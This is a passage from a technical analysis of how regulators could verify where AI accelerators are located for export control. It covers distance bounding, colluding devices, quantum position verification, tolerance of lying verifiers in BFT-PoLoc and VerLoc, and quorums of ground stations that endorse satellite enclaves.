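The risk is greater when restricted territory lies between the verifiers and the declared site. Suppose the regulator checked a site in Kazakhstan using only servers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A chip in Beijing could add delay until the best-fitting point was in Kazakhstan. The discs would still cover much of China, so the regulator should refuse to clear the chip even if the point fits well.

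### How much precision survives

Čapkun and Hubaux designed their method for radio devices that limit their processing time to a few nanoseconds. They based the tolerance on published tests of such equipment, in which the measured distances had a standard deviation of up to 1 metre. An attacker can move the calculated position by at most roughly the tolerance.

Signed pings over the internet need a far larger tolerance. Even with perfectly straight fibre to each verifier, the accelerator at (200, 100) would appear to be 335 km from A and B instead of 224 km, because light travels more slowly in fibre than in a vacuum. Five milliseconds of signing time would add another 750 km to every distance. A tolerance large enough to accept an honest accelerator would be larger than the triangle.

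Subtracting the usual delays would allow a smaller tolerance, but an operator with shorter delays could then make a measured distance too short, which the proof assumes is impossible. With today's accelerators, the overlap of the discs can help rule out a country, but verifiable multilateration can't confirm that an accelerator is in a particular data centre.

### Several devices that share a key

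The triangle proof also assumes that the attacker has only one device that can answer as the prover. Čapkun and Hubaux describe an attacker with several copies, who places one beside each verifier and has each copy wait before replying. In the example above, copies beside A and B could wait 1.49 milliseconds and a copy beside C 1.33 milliseconds. The three bounds would then agree on (200, 100), even though no device is there.

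The verifiers could try to prevent this by making each reply depend on all their challenges. Each would send a random number, timed so that all the numbers reached the claimed location at the same moment, and the prover would have to combine them before replying. A copy beside A would get A's number early but would have to wait for the others.

This doesn't work either. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that colluding devices can defeat every protocol of this kind that uses only classical messages, meaning ordinary data that anyone can copy. Their proof gives the attack explicitly.

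Draw a circle around the claimed location, small enough that no verifier is inside it. Place a device wherever a straight line from a verifier to the claimed location crosses the circle. If the circle has a radius of 30 km, light takes 0.1 milliseconds to go from its edge to its centre. The devices then do the following:

1. Each device intercepts the messages from its own verifier, 0.1 milliseconds before they would have reached the centre.
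2. It sends a copy of each message to all the others, and delays the copies with less far to go, so that every device can use the message exactly 0.2 milliseconds after the interception. Two points on the circle are never more than 60 km apart, so there is always enough time.
3. Every device now knows what an honest prover at the centre would have known 0.1 milliseconds earlier, and works out the same reply.
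4. Each device sends the reply to its own verifier. The reply starts 30 km closer than the centre, which saves 0.1 milliseconds, so it arrives exactly on time.

The verifiers receive the same messages at the same times as they would from an honest prover, so they can't detect the attack. The attack needs at most one device per verifier. Harder cryptographic puzzles don't help, because the colluders only have to solve what an honest prover would.

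For the attack to work, the devices must know all the prover's secrets and the verifiers' positions. They must also be able to intercept the messages, copy them in full and exchange them at the speed of light with no processing delay.

*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two verifiers with the prover midway between them. It shows that even colluders with all these advantages have to be inside an ellipsoid that surrounds both verifiers and grows with the delay the verifiers allow. So a quick reply to Singapore always shows the regulator that something holding the key is near Singapore, even if it isn't the chip.

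### Limiting what the colluders can store

Chandran and colleagues found that one way around their own result is to send more data than the colluders can store. In the simplest version, the prover is on a line between two verifiers. One verifier broadcasts a very long stream of random data, and the other sends a short key, timed to meet the stream at the claimed location. A prover there uses the key to calculate an answer from the stream as it passes, and returns the answer to the first verifier.

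A colluder between the first verifier and the claimed location sees the stream early but doesn't know which parts to keep without the key, while a colluder on the other side gets the key early but sees the stream too late to answer in time. The proof works if the colluders together can store only a fixed fraction of the stream. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the proof also needs a second strong restriction, that colluders can't compute joint functions of the data they receive.

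Assuming a limit on the suspect's storage would be hard to justify when the suspect owns a data centre. A connection of 10 gigabits per second delivers 1.25 gigabytes each second, and a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold 64 seconds of that data.

### Why the key has to stay in the chip

Chandran and colleagues mention that giving each prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone would also stop colluding copies. An accelerator with a device key is meant to be such hardware. If the key exists only inside one chip in Shenzhen, the operator's other machines can't produce that chip's responses. They can only relay messages to and from it, and the added delay reveals the relaying.

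An operator who extracted the key wouldn't need the attack with a circle of devices. The theorem assumes the cheat has no device at the claimed location, but the operator in Johor owns the declared site. It could put an ordinary computer there with a copy of the key and run the accelerator in Shenzhen. Every distance bound would be correct and the position would pass the triangle test, because the computer would be in Johor. Adding more verifiers or arranging them better wouldn't help.

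So the location check depends on the key staying inside the chip, however the verifiers are arranged. Čapkun and Hubaux warn that tamper-proofing has limits, and suggest that verifiers could also recognise each device by its radio signal. An accelerator connected by a network cable has no such signal. The GPU fingerprinting that Tee and Happel propose is a closer equivalent, but it is too slow to give a tight distance bound.

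### Hidden verifiers

Colluders need to know where the verifiers are, so a regulator might keep some locations secret. Čapkun and Hubaux suggest that moving the verifiers could prevent the attack with copied devices. But Chandran and colleagues report attacks on schemes with hidden and moving verifiers when the prover learns whether it passed, as it commonly does. That feedback lets a cheat adjust its delays and try again.

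An export regulator would struggle to withhold that feedback forever, since a failed check is supposed to have consequences for the operator. Hiding a server on the internet is also difficult, because a challenge normally carries a return address. The regulator could send the challenge through an intermediary, but the detour would add delay and loosen the distance bound. If the operator has put a copied key at the declared site, the computer there will correctly answer a hidden verifier too.

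### Quantum position verification

Quantum position verification prevents colluders from copying everything they intercept. In a basic version, one verifier sends the prover a photon, a single particle of light. Both verifiers also send random bits, timed to reach the claimed location together, and both sets of bits are needed to determine how the prover must measure the photon. A colluder near the first verifier can catch the photon, but it can't determine which measurement to make until the other verifier's bits arrive, and quantum physics prevents it from keeping one perfect copy and forwarding another.

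This protection is limited if colluders share entangled particles, whose measurements can give results more closely linked than classical physics allows. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues) showed that colluders who share unlimited entanglement can defeat any scheme of a very general form, while secure schemes exist against colluders who share none. Practical designs therefore try to make the attack require far more quantum resources than the honest prover needs.

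Three recent experiments show how far the technology has come:

- Kavuri and colleagues, many of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), placed two verifiers 195 metres apart with a prover between them. The prover passed 224 of 232 two-minute runs designed to resist colluders without shared entanglement. Each successful run limited the prover to a volume 4.5 times smaller than a classical check with the same delays could guarantee.
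- Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, located a prover to within 75 metres using verifiers about 2 km apart. They sent the classical messages through hollow-core fibre, which carries light at nearly its speed in a vacuum but is still expensive and uncommon.
- Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, used off-the-shelf parts over a distance of about 60 metres and needed 22 minutes of data. They list export controls among the possible uses.

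The off-the-shelf system has so far been shown to be secure only against an adversary who attacks every round in the same way. Resisting general attacks would require faster switches and about 500 million valid rounds instead of 260,000. Collecting that many rounds would take about a month at the experiment's rate, although the team expects better hardware to reduce this to around a second. The team also calculates that its design could reach over 100 km with low-loss fibre, compared with 6 km for the NIST system and 11 km for Fan-Yuan and colleagues' system.

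None of this is ready for data centres. *科学家利用量子纠缠特性首次完成位置验证* (2026), a report on the Chinese state broadcaster's website 央广网, says practical use of the NIST method may be more than ten years away.

The design closest to a data-centre check is still theoretical. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) proposes keeping all the quantum equipment inside the building, as a pair of entangled devices a short distance apart. The verifiers would exchange only ordinary messages with them, so no photons would have to survive a long trip through fibre. The security proof assumes that the devices respond instantly. Even a microsecond of delay matters at the scale of a building, but the paper leaves the detailed analysis of real processing delays to future work.

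A finished version would still locate the quantum equipment, not the accelerator. The theory has a related gap. Bartusek, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing security definitions guarantee only that part of a successful adversary is at the claimed location. An operator could leave the quantum devices in Johor and ship the accelerators to Shenzhen. To rule that out, the regulator would have to tie the quantum devices to the accelerators, either physically or with a key that can't leave the chip.

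## Ruling out a country when some verifiers lie

One Byzantine verifier can make the overlap of all the discs exclude the chip's true location. If the Singapore server lies about a chip in Shenzhen, its false disc can leave out all of China, and any overlap computed with that disc will then leave out China too. The regulator needs a rule that works even when it doesn't know which discs are false.

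### How many discs must miss the country

Suppose at most f of the n verifiers lie. Then at least n − f discs come from honest verifiers and contain the accelerator. The regulator can rule out a place if it lies outside at least f + 1 discs, because at least one of those discs must come from an honest verifier. If a place lies outside f or fewer discs, all of those discs could come from liars, so the regulator can't rule it out.

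To rule out a country, the regulator has to rule out every point in it. The easiest way is to find f + 1 discs that each miss the country completely. The quorum of two out of three in the Johor example is this rule with f = 1, because each endorsement means one server's disc misses China. For a large country, some verifiers might exclude the north and others the south, which is also enough as long as at least f + 1 discs miss each point.

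The remaining area can be in several pieces. Suppose three discs overlap in pairs but no point is in all three. If one verifier may be lying, the accelerator could be in any of the three overlaps, and the regulator has to check them all.

Suppose four verifiers are close together near a declared site, 400 km from the border of a restricted country. They report distance limits of 80, 150, 600 and 900 km. The 80 and 150 km discs miss the country, while the 600 and 900 km discs reach into it.

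| Liars allowed for (f) | Discs that must miss the country | Limit the regulator can rely on | Can it rule out the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 km | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 150 km | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 600 km | No |

If one verifier may be lying, it could be the one that reported 80 km, so the regulator must use the 150 km limit instead. If two may be lying, both of those limits could be false, and the next shortest reaches 200 km past the border. A regulator who sets f, the assumed number of liars, to one when there are two can therefore accept a smuggled chip.

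Availability requires more than safety. With f = 1, the four verifiers can safely clear an honest chip, but one liar can stop them. If the verifier with the 80 km limit refuses to report, only one disc misses the country, so the chip fails. Adding a hundred honest verifiers with 600 km limits wouldn't change this.

To guarantee that an honest chip can pass, the regulator needs f + 1 honest verifiers that can each rule out the country from their own measurement. Another f verifiers may refuse to help, so the regulator needs at least 2f + 1 that are close enough and well enough connected to do this. The four-verifier example has only two such verifiers, but f = 1 requires three.

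No rule can work with fewer close verifiers. Suppose only two verifiers are close to Johor. One reports that the chip is within 80 km, and the other that it is within 3,000 km. Either the chip is in Johor and the second verifier is lying, or the chip is in Shenzhen and the first is. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule can accept the chip in one and reject it in the other. The same argument applies whenever half of the close verifiers may be lying.

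Distant liars are easier to deal with because the regulator can count only discs that contain the declared site. Any disc around London that reaches Johor also covers much of China, so a lying verifier in London can't help the smuggler. A verifier can help rule out a country only if it is closer to the declared site than to that country. What matters is therefore the share of liars among verifiers near the site, which can be high even if few verifiers lie worldwide.

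Every region with accelerators needs its own group of 2f + 1 verifiers, which adds to the cost. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network, and recommend dense coverage near places with a high risk of diversion. They also suggest that chip makers set up the landmarks, which could put every verifier around a site under one company's control.

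### How a verifier can lie

A dishonest verifier helps a smuggler by understating its distance from the accelerator. It can do this without interfering with the network because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, whoever controls a landmark can falsify the travel times directly. Sending more pings or encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the false number comes from the machine that does the measuring.

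A verifier that overstates the distance can't get a smuggled chip accepted, since that only makes the disc larger, but it can hurt an honest company. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that regulators could assume the worst whenever the measurements can't rule out a restricted location. A rival who controlled enough verifiers could then make a legitimate data centre in Johor look like a smuggling operation. Refusing to report has the same effect as reporting an unlimited distance, but it is easier to notice, because an overstated distance looks like ordinary network congestion.

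A verifier can also lie about its own position. Suppose a server registered in Singapore is really in Shenzhen. It times a smuggled chip nearby, gets a correctly signed reply in 2 milliseconds, and reports that time accurately. The regulator then wrongly concludes that the chip is within 300 km of Singapore. IAPS proposes running such servers' software inside secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that can prove which software they are running. This would make it harder to alter the timing program, but it wouldn't show where the server is.

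The verifiers could check each other's positions by timing. A signal takes more than 16 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back, so a verifier in Shenzhen couldn't answer Kuala Lumpur as fast as one in Singapore could. But its owner could leave a computer in Singapore with a copy of the verifier's key to answer those checks. The regulator should therefore count a verifier in the wrong place as one of the f liars, even if its clock is accurate and its owner made an innocent mistake.

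### Finding a position takes more verifiers

Wireless network researchers had already studied a related problem, in which a device works out its own position from beacons that may lie. In *Towards a Theory of Robust Localization Against Malicious Beacon Nodes*, Zhong, Jadliwala and colleagues (2008) proved how many malicious beacons such a system can tolerate. With n beacons on a flat surface, no algorithm can guarantee a limit on the position error if (n − 2)/2 or more beacons are malicious. Some algorithms can if the number is (n − 3)/2 or less. In three dimensions, the corresponding thresholds are (n − 3)/2 and (n − 4)/2.

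| Task | Verifiers needed for f liars | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a country | 2f + 1, all close enough | 3 | 5 |
| Find a position on a flat surface | 2f + 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Find a position in three dimensions | 2f + 4 | 6 | 8 |

In the proof for a flat surface, the device could be at either of two positions that mirror each other across a line through two honest beacons. Each of those beacons measures the same distance in either case, so their measurements can't distinguish the positions. The remaining 2f beacons split into two equal groups, each supporting a different position, and either group could be lying. The two positions can be any distance apart, so there is no limit to how wrong any algorithm can be. One more honest beacon, off the line, is enough to determine the true position.

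When there are enough beacons, the device can choose a point that agrees with at least f + 3 of the measured distances. At least three of those are honest, which is enough to fix a point on a flat surface. Zhong and colleagues show that the error e is then limited by:

e < 2ε / sin(½ arcsin(γ sin(α/2)))

Here ε is the largest error an honest beacon makes, γ is the shortest distance between two beacons divided by the longest distance from a beacon to the device, and α is the smallest angle between lines drawn through pairs of beacons. If γ is 0.5 and α is 30 degrees, the limit is about 31 times ε, or about 310 metres for honest errors of up to 10 metres. The guarantee gets weaker as the beacons bunch together or approach a straight line, and the three servers around Johor are nearly in a straight line.

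The errors were much smaller in simulations by Zhong and colleagues, which placed 43 beacons in a square 500 metres wide. Up to 20 of the beacons were malicious, and the honest ones had errors of up to 50 metres. The average position error stayed below 25 metres.

This theory doesn't fit accelerators well because it assumes that the device itself is honest. An honest beacon's measurement then puts the device in a thin ring, at roughly the measured distance. If an operator can delay replies, the device may be much closer than measured, so the ring becomes a disc. Therefore 2f + 3 verifiers don't guarantee an accelerator's position. *Secure Distance-based Localization in the Presence of Cheating Beacon Nodes* (Jadliwala, Zhong and colleagues, 2009), the later and fuller version, also assumes that the maximum number of liars is known in advance. A regulator has to make the same assumption when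 it chooses f.

### How BFT-PoLoc drops suspicious measurements

*BFT-PoLoc* applies the rule for discs to the internet, and allows both the device and some of its verifiers to cheat. Its authors designed it for blockchain networks, where computers that don't trust each other need to prove where they are. It works like this:

1. The device claims a location. Every verifier within 2,000 km of that location exchanges signed pings with it and keeps the shortest of 20 round-trip times.
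2. Each verifier converts its time to a distance limit.
3. For every compass direction, a program works out how far someone could travel from the claimed location before leaving each verifier's disc.
4. In each direction, the program drops the smallest of these values, since a liar may have understated them, and keeps the smallest one left.
5. The largest value it keeps in any direction is the "uncertainty", meaning the farthest the device could be from where it claims to be.

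The calculation in step 3 is a piece of trigonometry. Let L be the verifier's distance limit and s its distance from the claimed location. Let a be the angle between the chosen direction and the direction that leads straight away from the verifier. The distance to the edge of the disc is:

R = √(L² − s² sin² a) − s cos a

If the limit is 300 km and the verifier is 100 km from the claimed location, then R, measured from the claimed location, is 200 km in the direction directly away from the verifier, 283 km at right angles to that direction, and 400 km in the direction of the verifier.

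The number of values the program drops depends on β, an upper limit on the share of Byzantine verifiers. *BFT-PoLoc* describes dropping the βn smallest of n values, but its formula drops one fewer. The formula is safe under the paper's assumption that there are fewer than βn liars. With ten verifiers and β = 0.3, that means at most two liars, so the third-smallest value is safe. But an illustration in the paper has three liars among ten verifiers, which would require the fourth-smallest value. A regulator can avoid this confusion by setting the maximum number of liars as a whole number f and always using the value in position f + 1.

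As written, the algorithm records a missing distance as zero, so it counts as one of the smallest values. Suppose two of ten verifiers understate their distances and the operator refuses to answer one honest verifier. The three smallest values are then the zero and the two understated distances, so the third-smallest comes from a liar. The safe choice is to treat a missing measurement as an unlimited distance.

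*BFT-PoLoc* proves two theorems about the uncertainty. The soundness theorem shows that even a cheating device can't be farther from its claimed location than the uncertainty. As with the f + 1 discs, this holds because at least one honest verifier must have reported a value no larger than the one the program keeps. The completeness theorem shows that no smaller figure would be safe given the same measurements, because the liars could be the verifiers whose values the program dropped, and the next value, from an honest verifier, could be exactly right.

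Both theorems require β to hold for the verifiers that check a particular device. *BFT-PoLoc* justifies this by assuming that the adversary corrupts verifiers at random locations. This assumption fits a smuggler poorly, because a smuggler would try to bribe the verifiers near Johor.

Random corruption doesn't guarantee safety for a small group either. Suppose 9 of 450 verifiers worldwide (2%) are Byzantine, and 20 of the 450 are near Johor. Even if the 9 are scattered at random, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is among the 20. A regulator who calculated 2% of 20, got 0.4 and dropped no values would then risk keeping a false one. An adversary who could choose its targets would corrupt nine of the 20.

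### Calibrating when verifiers don't trust each other

The soundness theorem also requires that no honest verifier converts a round-trip time to a distance that is too short. *BFT-PoLoc* tries to ensure this with a curve of the longest distance a verifier has recorded for each delay. The curve has to be conservative because, in calibration data, a delay of 30 milliseconds corresponded to distances from about 400 km to 1,500 km.

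In the version with trusted servers, each verifier calibrates against the servers up to 2,000 km away. It then adds any server farther away that replies within the longest delay it has recorded. Without these added servers, a device 3,000 km away with an unusually fast connection could appear to be within 2,000 km.

The other version has no trusted servers, so the verifiers ping each other. A lying verifier can then claim to be farther away than it is. Its replies seem to cover a long distance quickly, which raises the other verifiers' curves and makes their discs too large. To counter this, each verifier divides distance by delay for every measurement and discards the fraction β of measurements with the highest results. In a simulation with 400 verifiers, 20% of them doubled their reported distances, and this filter largely undid the effect.

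The filter reduces safety if the liars behave well during calibration, because it then discards the fastest honest routes instead, and the curve gives distances that are too short. *BFT-PoLoc* compensates by multiplying the curve by a correction factor, such as 1.2. That factor may still be too small if an operator has a faster route than any in the data. The working system used the trusted version of calibration.

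Using a fixed physical speed instead of a calibrated curve makes location estimates less precise. In the tests with 450 verifiers, 95% of honest devices had an uncertainty below 1,000 km with the calibrated curve, compared with about 67% with the speed of light in fibre. The share would be lower still with the speed of light in a vacuum. For a site as far from China as Johor, a regulator can accept this loss of precision more easily than a gap in the proof.

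### The field tests of BFT-PoLoc

The tests asked whether a device was in the United States. The team rented 37 cloud servers as verifiers, 34 of them in the US, two in Canada and one in Mexico. For the devices it used 450 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices that volunteers host. It also ran tests with 22 verifiers, and with 450 RIPE Atlas probes acting as verifiers. These are the results for honest devices in the US, with every verifier honest as well:

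| Verifiers | Devices with uncertainty below 100 km | Devices with uncertainty below 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

More verifiers helped partly because they used more internet providers, which made a direct route to the device more likely. Even with 450 verifiers, a few devices had such poor connections that the system couldn't locate them to within 1,000 km.

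The team then took 206 probes in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba and had them claim to be in the US. Every one had an uncertainty above 1,000 km. A threshold of 1,000 km therefore rejected all the false claims, but it also rejected 5% of honest devices with 450 verifiers, 15% with 37 and 20% with 22. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km reduced honest rejections to 2% with 450 verifiers, but 10% of the false claims were accepted.

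The 1,000 km threshold may look better than it is, because the team chose it after seeing the results for these same false claims. The probes also answered ordinary pings, which need no signature, so the results don't include the time an accelerator takes to sign.

Relaying traffic was a poor way to fake a location, as the physics predicts. Eight devices in Europe and South America sent their traffic through servers in Virginia and Texas to appear to be in the United States. The uncertainty in their location was at least about 5,000 km without the detour and rose to more than 9,000 km in the worst case with it.

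There is much less evidence on lying verifiers. The team considered cases in which 2%, 5% or 10% of the 450 verifiers were Byzantine, dropped a matching share of the values, and counted how many devices still had an uncertainty below 1,000 km. They don't describe what lies, if any, the verifiers told. They also write of dropping the highest values, while the algorithm drops the smallest. This is probably a slip, because the team found that honest devices became harder to confirm, which dropping the highest values wouldn't cause. Dropping the highest would also leave the understated distances in place.

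*BFT-PoLoc* concludes that the system withstands up to 2% Byzantine verifiers with an error rate of 12%. As worded, the 12% applies to devices that lie about their location. It is more likely to be the share of honest devices the system rejected, because the result comes from a count of the devices it could confirm.

The soundness theorem also holds for 10% or 30% liars, provided β is set high enough, but the uncertainty grows as the program drops more values. Allowing for 2% of 450 verifiers means dropping nine values in each direction, so confirming a device takes at least ten verifiers with short limits in each direction. Few devices have that many well-connected verifiers all around them, so availability suffers even at 2%, although the theorem still guarantees safety. IAPS recommends the method for export control partly because it "maintains accuracy even when a fraction of landmarks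 are compromised", but in the tests on real networks that fraction was small and accuracy fell considerably.

An export regulator has an easier task than these tests suggest, because it doesn't need a short limit in every direction. When the team ignored a 60-degree sector around the worst direction, the share of devices it could confirm within 1,000 km rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. A regulator checking a chip in Johor can ignore the Indian Ocean but not the direction of China, though it can accept an uncertainty of well over 1,000 km towards Hainan. At the site in northern Vietnam, even the 1,000 km threshold would be too loose to rule out China.

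The method is also used commercially, but without tolerance for lying verifiers. EigenCloud's *Verifying the Physical World* describes Witness Chain, a service from the company behind *BFT-PoLoc* that selects up to 128 verifiers for each check. A central coordinator runs the checks, and EigenCloud lists tolerance for some adversarial verifiers as a future aim. Anyone who compromised the coordinator could falsify results without bribing any verifiers, unless each verifier signed its own endorsement, as ground stations do in a recent satellite protocol.

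### Assigning verifiers at random

*VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) reported a much higher tolerance for liars. Its system is for networks such as Tor and Nym, which hide who is communicating with whom by passing messages through servers in several countries. Every server proves its own location and helps check the others.

To prevent a dishonest server from choosing its verifiers, each server first commits to a key and a declared location. The network then publishes an unpredictable random number, which together with the key determines which other servers, usually 80 or more, will time its responses. The two servers in each pair time each other, so a false report from one may conflict with the other's measurement.

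The system calculates the most likely country for each server and a confidence score, which is the share of the server's pairings in which both measurements imply a plausible signal speed. A server that claims to be closer to an honest partner than it is can't shorten the partner's measurement, so the signal appears implausibly slow. The system rejects any server with a score below 0.2. Without this score, an attacker who controlled 5% of the servers succeeded in between a third and half of its false claims.

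Kohls and Diaz simulated 1,000 servers in 15 European countries and increased the share that lied about where they were:

| Malicious servers | False locations accepted | True locations wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 23 |
| 25% | 0 | 58 |
| 30% | 3 | 105 |
| 35% | 3 | 151 |

Here too, availability degraded before safety did. *BFT-PoLoc* reports the farthest a device could be from its claimed location, while *VerLoc* picks the most likely country and rejects results that look inconsistent. Because of this difference, the table doesn't show that *VerLoc* is ten times as robust as *BFT-PoLoc*. *VerLoc*'s 20% to 25% comes from a simulation with malicious servers at random places, and no theorem supports it.

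A careful attacker could succeed more often. Kohls and Diaz note that a false claim is easier to pass off in a small country, close to a border, or where most of the verifiers are on one side. In their simulations, 95% of the failed checks in Spain involved verifiers concentrated in one direction, compared with about 20% in Romania. They leave attacks that exploit these conditions to future work.

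In a test on 943 European servers in the Nym network, a simpler version had a median error of 60 km and an average error of 178 km. This is evidence that the method is accurate, but not that it resists liars, because no attacks on the network were known at the time.

Random assignment would help an export regulator only if it had many more than 2f + 1 verifiers near each site. If f is one and the regulator has exactly three verifiers near Johor, it has to use all three every time, so a smuggler knows which ones to bribe.

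### A test on rented GPUs

Few tests have been published since 2024. *GPoS* (2025), a proposal for spreading blockchain computers more widely around the world, still lists *BFT-PoLoc* and *VerLoc* among recent location systems. It takes locations as given instead of measuring them.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured the locations of rented Nvidia GPUs. In one test, 169 RIPE Atlas probes timed replies from a machine with a B200. One probe reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location. That location was wrong, so the probe unintentionally behaved like a Byzantine verifier. Alpay and Alpay discarded it by finding the location consistent with the most probes' timings. Timings from the other 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of its declared data centre and ruled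 out all 11 false locations tested.

The result depended on having a probe nearby. The closest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine that answered was at most 79 km away at the speed of light in fibre, or about 120 km in a vacuum. For an older V100 GPU, the nearest honest probe gave a limit of 298 km. Alpay and Alpay conclude that enforcement needs honest landmarks close to the site. The probes timed an open network port, not a signed reply from the GPU, so the timing by itself located only the machine that answered.

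Choosing the location that most verifiers agree on works well against random mistakes but can fail when the operator is also cheating. Suppose a chip is in Shenzhen and its operator delays every reply, so that 168 honest verifiers report discs large enough to contain both Shenzhen and Johor. One lying verifier near Johor reports a disc of 80 km. All 169 discs contain Johor and only 168 contain Shenzhen, so the majority method picks Johor. Under the f + 1 rule with f = 1, the regulator would need a second disc that excludes Shenzhen before ruling it out, and no honest verifier can supply one because the chip is there.

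## How a quorum of ground stations endorses a satellite's location

In *Space Fabric* (Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom, 2026), the verifiers are ground stations and the prover is a computer on a satellite. The stations check whether the computer is in orbit, and each signs its own endorsement. Anyone can count the signatures, so no trusted coordinator is needed.

Putting a computer in orbit protects it from tampering. On Earth, attackers have broken secure enclaves by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory, which they can't do to a satellite without reaching it. But a customer has to know that the computer is on the satellite, because an identical one in a laboratory could give the same answers.

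*SpaceTEE* (2017) had already proposed that a satellite create its own keys after launch and broadcast the public key, which people would trust once enough ground stations agreed on it. Space Fabric calculates how many stations are needed when an adversary controls some and intercepts the radio links of others.

### From launch to certificate

The Satellite Execution Assurance Protocol (SEAP) runs in a secure enclave on the satellite. The enclave receives the ground stations' public keys before launch. The rest happens in orbit:

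1. **Key generation.** The enclave creates a key pair. The signing key never leaves the hardware.
2. **Hello.** When the satellite comes into range, a ground station sends it a signed message containing a fresh random number, and notes the time.
3. **Reply.** The enclave checks the station's signature and signs the random number with its new key. It sends this back with its public key and an attestation that a genuine enclave created the key.
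4. **Endorsement.** The station checks the signature and the attestation, and that the exchange began no more than W seconds ago. It then signs the satellite's public key together with the current time.
5. **Certificate.** The enclave collects endorsements as it passes over more stations. When it has enough of them with timestamps less than W seconds apart, it bundles them and signs the bundle.

Anyone with the stations' public keys can check the certificate without contacting the stations. The satellite needs to get this endorsement only once. After that, it gives a customer a fresh attestation, which Rezabek and colleagues estimate would take 100 to 200 milliseconds.

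The keys are created in orbit, so nobody could have copied them on the ground. The design stores them in two security chips from different makers, NXP and Tropic Square, and both chips must sign each attestation. Someone with access to the board before launch could still switch it on and make it create its keys early. To prevent this, the enclave's software checks that the key storage is empty before it creates any keys, and the attestation lets a station confirm that this software is running.

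### Why intercepted links count twice

An adversary can take over a ground station or intercept the link between an honest station and the satellite. In the second case, the station receives replies from an enclave in the adversary's laboratory and endorses that enclave as if it were the satellite.

Let f be the number of corrupt stations and c the number of links that the adversary can intercept at the same time. A quorum of f + c + 1 might seem safe, because at least one endorsement would have to come from an honest station with a clear link. But the adversary can switch links. Rezabek and colleagues assume only that each interception lasts at least W seconds, and they give an example with W = 6 and c = 1:

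| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The adversary intercepts station A's link |
| 3 s | Station A endorses the laboratory's enclave |
| 6 s | The adversary releases A's link and intercepts station B's |
| 7 s | Station B endorses the laboratory's enclave |

The adversary never held more than one link at a time, yet it has two endorsements only 4 seconds apart. It can't get a third in the same window, because it would have to start and finish the middle interception in less than 6 seconds. The laboratory's enclave can therefore collect at most f + 2c endorsements, and the safe quorum is:

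quorum = f + 2c + 1

Requiring the timestamps to be closer together doesn't help. If the limit were 3 seconds, the adversary could delay messages so that A signed at 5 seconds and B at 7.

Suppose there are 20 stations, of which 6 are corrupt, and the adversary can intercept 2 links at once. The quorum is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and the laboratory can get at most 10 endorsements. If the adversary can't intercept any links, the formula gives f + 1, the same as the number of discs that must miss a country on Earth.

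### Whether 20 stations are enough

A quorum of 11 provides safety, but availability is less certain. If the 6 corrupt stations do not endorse a genuine satellite, 14 honest ones remain. Blocking the links of 2 honest stations leaves 12, which is still enough for a quorum.

The adversary can also move its blocking from one link to another. A satellite in low orbit is in range of each station only for short passes, so the adversary could block two stations during their passes and then another two during theirs. Four honest stations would then be unable to endorse the satellite, leaving it with 10 endorsements, one fewer than it needs.

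To guarantee a certificate in any given window, the number of stations n has to satisfy:

n ≥ 2f + 4c + 1

That is 21 in this example. With 20, the satellite might have to try again in a later window. Because each interception lasts at least W, a window that opens just as an interception begins can contain at most three blocked stations. That leaves exactly 11 honest stations, and all of them would need a pass during the window.

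Rezabek and colleagues give a minimum of 2f + 1 stations for replacing the group of stations, but no minimum for endorsing a satellite. Their planning figures include a sparse network of 8 to 12 stations with f = 2 and c = 2, which makes the quorum 7. The formula above requires 13 stations to guarantee availability. With 12, an adversary that switched links could leave the satellite with only 6 endorsements.

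Adding stations does not help if the satellite's operator cuts the enclave off from all of them. Rezabek and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that the enclave keep a regular count that would later reveal a gap. This is less of a concern for an export regulator, because an operator gains nothing by cutting off its own chips.

### A window of 12 hours

A satellite 500 km up orbits the Earth in about 95 minutes and might pass only one or two stations per orbit. Rezabek and colleagues estimate that it would need 6 to 11 hours to collect 7 endorsements, so they set W to 12 hours. A geostationary satellite could finish in minutes because it stays above the same part of the Earth, always in view of its stations.

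The long window weakens the argument for the quorum because W is also the shortest time an adversary is assumed to stay on one link. That assumption may be reasonable for six seconds, but when W is 12 hours, the formula is safe only if an adversary that has intercepted one station's link can't move to another for that long.

The paper's justification is that the adversary would need directional radio equipment near each station and couldn't move it faster than the satellite moves. Since a pass lasts only 5 to 10 minutes, this might explain why one team can't attack two stations during the same pass, but not why it couldn't attack another station later that day. An adversary that broke into the stations' communications software remotely might switch between stations in seconds.

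Suppose switching takes 2 hours. An adversary that can hold one link at a time could then mislead up to 7 stations in a 12-hour window. With f = 6 and c = 2, the quorum would have to be 6 + 14 + 1 = 21, but only 20 stations exist. If the adversary could switch after every pass, it could mislead each station in turn, and no quorum would be safe.

A regulator would do better to estimate how long an adversary needs to switch, then add enough stations along the satellite's path to collect the endorsements within that time. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that certified satellites could also endorse new ones, but one falsely certified satellite could then help others get false certificates.

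### The relay that ground stations can't detect

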